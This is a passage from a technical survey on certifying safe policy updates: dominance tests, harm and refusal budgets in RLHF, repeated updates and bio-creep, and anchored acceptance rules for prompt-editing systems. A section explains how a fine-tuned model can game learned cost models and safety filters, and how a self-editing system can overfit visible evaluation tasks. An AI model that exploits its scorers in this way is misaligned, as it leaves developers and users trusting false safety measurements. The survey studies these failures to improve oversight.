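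For the same reason, the lack of a fixed zero in the scores matters again here. A constant shared by all prompts shifts both models' quantiles equally, but separate constants for each prompt can reorder the responses. In the earlier two-prompt example, the new model's costs are −2 and 0 and the reference's are −2 and 1, so the new model dominates. Adding 3 to both models' costs on one prompt can change these to −2 and 3 for the new model and 1 and 1 for the reference, and the new model no longer dominates. Establishing dominance therefore requires anchored scores, although estimating the difference in average cost does not.

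Chittepu and colleagues give no finite-sample certificate in their main results. They use no held-out test, and their propositions concern the true quantiles. A developer could add a test using the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, which bounds the error of a measured distribution at all cost levels at once. With 4,000 independent responses from each model and δ = 0.05, the combined margin of error for the two models is about 4.3 percentage points. If the new model does no worse than the reference at any cost level in the samples, the developer can conclude that its true share of responses above any given cost is at most 4.3 points higher than the reference's.

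This method cannot certify dominance with no slack, because at the highest costs both shares are close to zero and the difference between them cannot exceed the margin. Reducing the margin to a tenth of a point would take about 7.4 million responses from each model. The rare catastrophic answers that were the reason for looking beyond the average are the hardest part of the distribution to certify.

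### Fixed budgets for harm and refusal

Other recent work still sets limits in advance, but states them as rates that a user can understand. *Safety as a Budget* (Han, 2026) fine-tunes a model that reads images and text, with budgets of 10% each for harmful assistance and for refusing legitimate requests. An existing model estimates each response's probability of harm or refusal, and each budget's Lagrange multiplier is adjusted according to the average estimate.

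The average score can differ from the true rate. If it exceeds the true rate by b, a multiplier that settles between its minimum and maximum will hold the true rate at the budget minus b. In Han's experiment, the scorer gave benign requests an average refusal probability of 0.18, although only 2% of the responses were refusals. With a refusal budget of 0.10, the true rate would therefore have had to be 0.10 − 0.16 = −0.06, which is impossible. The multiplier kept rising, which pushed the model to refuse less and largely cancelled the effect of the harm budget. Harmful responses on held-out prompts fell only from 8.9% without a budget to 7.6% with one.

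Han corrected the scores with a curve fitted to labelled responses; about 200 per question were enough. Harmful responses then fell to an average of 4.8% over three runs, and were less common in every run than without a budget. A single model with this rate on the roughly 1,025 prompts would have a 95% upper bound of about 5.9%, well within the budget as the independent judge measured it.

Over the same runs, the refusal rate on 100 held-out benign requests rose from 1.3% to 4%, though it was at most 2% on a larger set of 400. A 10% budget allows such a rise, but it would have counted as a possible loss under a limit relative to the earlier model.

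A relative limit would also have avoided most of the error in the refusal scores. Their bias stayed between 0.14 and 0.18 throughout training, so it would nearly cancel in a comparison between two models from that run. The bias in the harm scores changed as the model changed, so it would not have cancelled.

Proofs about fixed limits go further than Han's experiments but rely on strong assumptions. In *Provably Efficient Direct Primal-Dual Optimization for Constrained Preference Learning*, Wei, Guo and colleagues (2025) bound how far errors in the learned preferences can push a model over its limit. They set the limit at zero for simplicity, but comparisons alone can't determine where zero lies, so it must be fixed using other information. They also study a limit on how likely annotators are to judge a response the more harmful one in a comparison. This limit doesn't require a zero point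 because it is relative.

Chen and colleagues go further and require every model that the developer runs during training to stay within the limits, including the slightly altered copies used to estimate gradients. They add a term to the objective that grows without bound as the model approaches a limit, and they shorten each step so that the model cannot cross one. With m limits, each step depends on 2m + 1 estimates, and they use a union bound to limit the chance that any of these is inaccurate. In their experiments, the method always stayed within the limits. A Lagrangian method came closer to the best reward but crossed the limits repeatedly.

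The guarantee requires a starting model that meets every limit with some room to spare, and Chen and colleagues suggest using the reference model. It also requires a great many human judgments, a number that grows as ε⁻⁸ + p⁵ε⁻⁷, ignoring constants and logarithms, where ε is the permitted error and p is the number of adjustable parameters. Chen and colleagues stress that the leading term, ε⁻⁸, does not depend on p, but it is the larger term only when ε is below 1/p⁵. With ten parameters and an error of 0.1, the second term is a trillion.

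### Can the new model game the cost model?

HC-RLHF, RAD and the two-score test all rely on learned scores, and training rewards the new model for exploiting errors in those scores. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites experiments by Gao, Schulman and Hilton in which optimising against an imperfect reward model eventually lowered quality as measured by a better one. A scorer that is accurate on average can still fail in this way. The statistical survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains that optimisation can concentrate on the responses that the scorer overrates.

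Dai and colleagues' cost models made many errors that fine-tuning could exploit. They ranked about three in four pairs of responses correctly, and after the first round they identified harmful responses with about 85% accuracy.

Even rare errors by a safety filter matter when a system chooses among many responses. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (2026) studies systems that generate N responses, discard those that a safety filter rejects and return the one with the highest reward. Suppose 2% of the accepted responses are unsafe, and these have the highest rewards because they comply with harmful requests. The user then receives an unsafe answer 2% of the time if there is one accepted response, and 64% of the time if there are 50.

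Testing on new prompts keeps a model from passing merely because it fits the training prompts, but this problem remains because the same cost model scores the new responses and makes the same mistakes. HC-RLHF's 30 trials could not have revealed these mistakes, since the researchers also used the cost model to judge failure.

Subtracting the reference model's score does not help much either, because it removes only the errors that affect both models alike, and gaming the cost model produces errors in the new model's score alone. Suppose the reference model gives harmful answers to 10% of prompts and the cost model catches nine tenths of them, for a measured rate of 9%. The new model gives harmful answers to 12% of prompts, but they are worded so that the cost model catches only half, for a measured rate of 6%. The new model passes the relative test even though it is more harmful, and testing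 on more prompts only makes the developer more confident in the wrong result.

The objection means that δ cannot be read as the chance of releasing a more harmful model, but it does not show that constrained fine-tuning fails. In the Safe RLHF experiment, each round collected new judgments on the current model's responses and trained new scorers, and human labels confirmed the large drop in harmful responses. An independent judge and a human audit also confirmed Han's gains.

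The certificate requires a scorer that training has not optimised against, and human annotators are affordable for a final test. Suppose the two models are equally harmful overall, but the new one is more harmful on 5% of prompts and less harmful on another 5%. A paired test with δ = 0.05 and a slack of two percentage points passes 80% of the time with about 1,550 prompts, or 3,100 labelled responses. Since each label is either "safe" or "harmful", the result does not depend on where the zero of any score is set.

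Annotators also make mistakes. In the Safe RLHF project, they agreed on only 67% of safety comparisons. If they mislabel a fifth of responses at random, a true rise of two percentage points in harmful answers is measured as a rise of 1.2 points, so the test must use a slack of 1.2 points to guard against a true rise of two.

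## Repeated improvement and the choice of baseline

A hospital or developer that has released one certified policy will usually want to release another. It can use data collected under the current policy to find a further change, and the obvious baseline for testing that change is the current policy. Each update can then meet the joint guarantee while the policies drift steadily away from the original policy's levels of reward and constraint cost.

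### Ten small losses and ten small risks

Let π₀ be the original policy and π_t the policy after round t. The total change on objective k is the sum of the changes in each round:

ρₖ(π_T) − ρₖ(π₀) = [ρₖ(π₁) − ρₖ(π₀)] + … + [ρₖ(π_T) − ρₖ(π_{T−1})]

If every round's guarantee holds, each bracket is at least −ζ, so the sum is at least −Tζ. With a slack of ζ = 0.02, an objective can therefore worsen by up to 0.2 over ten rounds.

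Suppose the clinic without patient groups allows a slack of 0.01 on side effects, and each round raises the probability of treatment B by 0.2. Every round then raises the success rate by 0.04 and the side-effect rate by 0.01, which is within the slack. After four rounds everyone receives B, and the side-effect rate has risen from 0.06 to 0.10. If the clinic had compared each new policy with the original one, it would have stopped after one round, at a side-effect rate of 0.07.

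Failure probabilities also add up over repeated rounds. By the union bound, ten rounds at δ = 0.05 have a combined failure probability of at most 0.5. The 2015 paper on high-confidence policy improvement gave the bound for k rounds as 2δ, and Thomas (2017) corrected it to kδ in *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015*. He left open whether the slightly smaller bound 1 − (1 − δ)^k, about 0.4 for ten rounds, also holds for that paper's repeated algorithm. It holds if every round tests its candidate only on records gathered after the previous decision, because the chance of an error is then at most δ whatever happened in earlier rounds. Rounds that end in "no solution found" count toward k, since each test of a bad candidate is another chance to accept it by mistake.

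### Shrinking the failure probability

A user who plans T rounds can give each one δ/T. If the number of rounds is unknown, round t can instead have

δ_t = 6δ / (3.1416² · t²)

These shares add up to δ over an unlimited number of rounds, because 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … = π²/6. The table shows the schedule for δ = 0.05 and the number of records each test needs under Hoeffding's inequality, relative to a single test at 0.05.

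| Round | Failure probability allowed | Relative number of records |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.030 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 0.0076 | 1.63 |
| 5 | 0.0012 | 2.24 |
| 10 | 0.00030 | 2.70 |
| 100 | 0.0000030 | 4.24 |

With ten planned rounds, an equal split multiplies the records by 1.77, as it does for ten objectives.

Shrinking the slack in the same way requires far more data. Sharing a total slack of 0.02 among ten rounds leaves 0.002 for each. If a new policy leaves an objective unchanged, the number of records needed to certify it grows with the inverse square of the slack, so every round would need a hundred times as many. Keeping the slack at 0.02 in each round and fixing the baseline requires much less data.

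### A floor fixed at the original policy

Thomas and colleagues did this in the incremental form of their algorithm, which they named Daedalus. It handles a single return, and its floor stays at the estimated return of the initial policy. The algorithm keeps a list of policies that have passed, starting with the initial one, and repeats three steps:

1. Run the policy on the list with the highest estimated return for a set number of episodes.
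2. Add the new trajectories to the training and test sets, then choose a candidate and compute its lower bound as in a single round.
3. If the bound reaches the floor and the candidate has a higher estimated return than every policy on the list, add it to the list and empty the test set.

The last step empties the test set because the test result decides which policy runs next, so old test trajectories would influence the candidates they are later used to test. Thomas and colleagues still kept these trajectories in their experiments, arguing that the bias is small and that the benefit of a larger test set far outweighs it. Their analysis does not cover this version after the first change of policy. Its measured error rate was zero on a small grid problem, zero in only ten runs on an advertising problem, and below 0.6% on the mountain-car problem, where 5% was allowed.

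Repeated improvement can also lead to higher returns. With 200 mountain-car trajectories, a single round of improvement reached an average return of about 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the incremental algorithm reached between 0.7 and 0.86. An improved policy produces more of the episodes that a still better policy would, which gives tighter bounds on the better policy.

The user can also raise the floor to the estimated return of the latest policy, as *Automated Driving with Evolution Capability* does after every accepted update. If there is only one return and no slack is allowed, the policy then never gets worse, as long as every bound is correct and the current policy's return is known. Several objectives usually require some slack, and the losses it allows can add up over repeated updates.

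### Bio-creep in medical software

Drug researchers call this kind of decline bio-creep. It can occur when each new drug has to be no worse than the last one approved, within a margin. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, studied it in diagnostic software that its manufacturer keeps updating. An update is acceptable if no measure of accuracy falls by more than a margin and at least one improves.

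One simulation measured the software's sensitivity (the share of sick people it detects) and specificity (the share of healthy people it clears). Each update lowered one measure by 0.025 and raised the other by 0.0125, alternating which one fell. With a margin of 0.05, every update was acceptable compared with the one before, but each pair of updates lowered both measures by 0.0125. A rule that tested updates against the latest approved version consistently let the software deteriorate.

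The rule that tested updates against the first version did badly in a second simulation, where updates improved for 15 rounds and then alternated between decline and recovery. Once the software had improved, it could lose most of its gains and still match the first version, so this rule behaved almost as if it approved everything. The rule that tested against the latest version had the best average accuracy in this simulation.

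Feng and colleagues therefore test each update against every approved version, from oldest to newest, each time at the full error level. They also limit the expected number of bad approvals within a moving window, which they set to 0.2 per 15 rounds in their simulations. Each test uses part of this allowance, which becomes available again when the test leaves the window. This keeps the allowance from running out, but it permits about two bad approvals in 150 rounds. A schedule of shrinking failure probabilities instead limits the risk over the whole run.

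### Three comparison points for a system that edits its own prompt

Hamm and Zhang (2026), in *TAME*, prove a bound for a whole run of updates. They study language-model systems that rewrite their own prompts, the standing instructions that the model receives with each task. A prompt h has a true score s_c(h) between 0 and 1 on each category c of task, such as arithmetic or geometry. In each round a language model proposes a new prompt h′, and the system estimates the scores of both prompts, written ŝ. It accepts h′ only if

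average over c of [ ŝ_c(h′) − ŝ_c(h) ] ≥ τ

and

ŝ_c(h′) ≥ a_c − η for every category c

The margin τ prevents the system from accepting an edit that looks better only because of noise. The tolerance η serves as the slack, and a_c is the comparison point, which Hamm and Zhang call the anchor.

| Comparison point | Value of a_c | Guaranteed limit on a category's loss |
|---|---|---|
| Current state | Estimate for the prompt in use | None that is independent of the number of edits |
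| Starting state | First estimate for the first prompt | η + 2ε below its starting level |
| Best level reached | Highest estimate recorded for any accepted prompt, including the first | η + 2ε below its level at any earlier prompt |

Here ε is the largest error in any estimate during the run. If h₀ is the first prompt and h_t a later one in use, the proof for the starting state takes one line:

s_c(h_t) ≥ ŝ_c(h_t) − ε ≥ ŝ_c(h₀) − η − ε ≥ s_c(h₀) − η − 2ε

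The first and last steps allow for errors in the two estimates, and the middle step is the acceptance rule. The number of accepted edits does not appear because the comparison point is fixed. The same argument works for the best level, which never falls and is at least as high as the estimate for every prompt used earlier.

The limit of η + 2ε cannot be made smaller. Suppose η = 0.02 and ε = 0.05, and a category's true starting score of 0.80 is measured as 0.75. A new prompt with a true score of 0.68, measured as 0.73, just passes. The true loss is 0.12, which is exactly η + 2ε.

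### How the current state lets losses add up

Hamm and Zhang construct a chain of edits to show that comparing with the current state gives no such protection, even when every score is known exactly. There are two categories, and after i edits their scores are

( 1 − iη, i(η + 2τ) )

Each edit lowers the first category's score by η, which is within the tolerance, and raises the average by exactly τ. The system therefore accepts every edit, and after k edits the first score has fallen by kη. With η = 0.02 and τ = 0.005, ten edits lower it from 1 to 0.80, while the average rises from 0.50 to 0.55. The chain can continue for 33 edits, by which point the first score has fallen to 0.34.

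A longer example distinguishes all three comparison points. The first category rises from 0.50 to 0.80 in six edits. Each proposal after that lowers it by 0.019 and raises the average by 0.008. The tolerance is again 0.02.

| Comparison point | First category at the end | Average at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Current state | 0.325 | 0.650 |
| Starting state | 0.496 | 0.578 |
| Best level reached | 0.781 | 0.458 |

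The starting-state baseline protects only the original 0.50, so the category can lose nearly everything it gained. The best-level baseline protects the gain but has the lowest average of the three.

### Losses that the final prompt did not show

Hamm and Zhang tested five acceptance rules with a small language model, Qwen3-4B, which both edited the prompt and solved mathematical tasks in six categories. They ran each rule 15 times, with 50 proposed edits per run. They counted a category as lost if its score fell more than 0.2 below its starting level under any prompt the system adopted. The first rule in the table accepts any prompt with a higher average score on one fixed set of tasks. The others use 100 new tasks per category for each decision and require a margin of two standard errors.

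| Rule | Gain in average score | Accepted edits per run | Runs that lost a category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any higher average | 0.44 | 9.7 | 7 of 15 |
| Higher average by a margin | 0.40 | 5.1 | 6 of 15 |
| Margin and current state | 0.34 | 4.1 | 0 of 15 |
| Margin and starting state | 0.37 | 5.2 | 0 of 15 |
| Margin and best level | 0.34 | 3.6 | 0 of 15 |

The two rules that used only the average lost a category in 13 of 30 runs, while the two with a fixed or rising comparison point lost none in 30 runs. In all 13 runs, the average was above its starting level when the loss appeared. In one, a single edit raised the average from 0.39 to 0.61 while geometry fell from 0.29 to 0.08. The lost category had recovered by the final prompt in all 13 runs, so checking only the final prompt would have missed every loss.

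This is good evidence for checking every category, but it does not show that the current state is a bad baseline, since the rule that compares against the current state lost no category either. With about four accepted edits per run, losses had little chance to add up. The theorem does not explain the absence of losses, because with 100 tasks per category it allows a category to fall by about half the scale.

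The simulations, which ran for 300 proposals, show this accumulation. When improvements in one category often harmed another, comparing with the current state lost a category in 5% to 15% of runs after 100 proposals and in 20% to 58% after 300, depending on the problem. Comparing with either the starting state or the best level lost a category in under 1% of runs. However, when the baseline was the starting state, some category fell more than 0.2 below its own best level in up to 66% of runs, compared with at most 2% when the baseline was the best level.

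### Fewer updates and more evaluation data

Any edit that passes when compared with the best level also passes when compared with the starting state, so the stricter comparison can only reduce the number of acceptable edits. In the simulations with strong conflict between categories, comparing with the starting state gained 0.13 to 0.20 less in average score than accepting every edit that raised the average. In one of these problems, it accepted no edits, even with exact scores, because every useful edit lowered the score in some category too much.

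Certifying the edits also takes a lot of data. Hamm and Zhang ran further simulations with margins and sample sizes for which their theorems hold with high probability. With 100 tasks per category, the margin was so large that the system accepted only one edit in 18,000 runs. With moderate conflict, the starting-state rule achieved 42% of the gain possible with exact scores when it had 1,200 tasks per category, and 86% with 20,000. With 20,000 tasks per category, each decision requires 240,000 scored answers, so a run of 300 decisions requires 72 million.

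None of the 608,743 edits accepted in these simulations lowered the true average, and the two protected rules kept every category within the theorem's limit. But when edits were compared with the current state, a category fell by as much as 0.50, even though the average was certified at every step.

A system can save data by reusing one hidden set of tasks, provided that the proposer learns only whether each edit was accepted. With T decisions and at most k acceptances, there are at most (T + 1)^k possible histories of accepted and rejected edits. A union bound over these histories covers everything the proposer could have learned from the set. For 300 decisions and at most ten acceptances, the reused set must be about 5.8 times as large as a fresh set for one test, but it replaces 300 fresh sets, so the total number of tasks needed falls by a factor of about 50.

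The baseline gives little protection if the proposer can see the evaluation tasks. In simulations where the proposer could write fixes for individual tasks, 68% of runs lost a category despite a check against the starting state on those same tasks.

### From prompts to logged decisions

The reasoning about baselines also applies to policies learned from logs. A hospital can store an upper bound on the original policy's return for each objective and require every later candidate's lower bound to be no more than the slack below it. With a schedule of shrinking failure probabilities, the total loss relative to the original policy stays within that same slack, however many updates the hospital makes.

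Getting the estimates is harder, because a hospital sees only the result of the treatment it gave, and each new log comes from the changed policy. If the clinic ends up giving B to everyone, its new logs contain no patients on A, so it cannot use them to evaluate the original policy or any candidate that would bring A back. A prompt-editing system, by contrast, can run any prompt, old or new, on fresh tasks, so its estimates are as precise for a radical edit as for a small one. Feng and colleagues can likewise apply every earlier version of the software to a new patient's scan, because they consider only software that makes predictions and does not choose treatments.

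S-OPT, the baseline-bootstrapping method of Satija and colleagues, has a related problem. If the hospital applies it only to the newest log, the baseline is the current policy, so the losses allowed in each round add up. The hospital could keep the original baseline by pooling the logs from every round, since the effects of an action in a given state do not depend on which policy chose it. The error limits would then have to account for how earlier results influenced which actions appear in later logs.

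A recorded baseline value can also go out of date. Suppose the clinic's patients become healthier, and every treatment's success rate rises by 0.05. A policy that is 0.04 worse than the original would now have a success rate of 0.55 and, with enough data, would pass against the original's recorded 0.54. The clinic can guard against this by continuing to treat a random share of patients under the original policy, which also keeps A in the logs. But if 200 of 2,000 patients remain on that policy, its estimated success rate has a 95% one-sided margin of about 0.06, and those patients miss any gains from the later policies.
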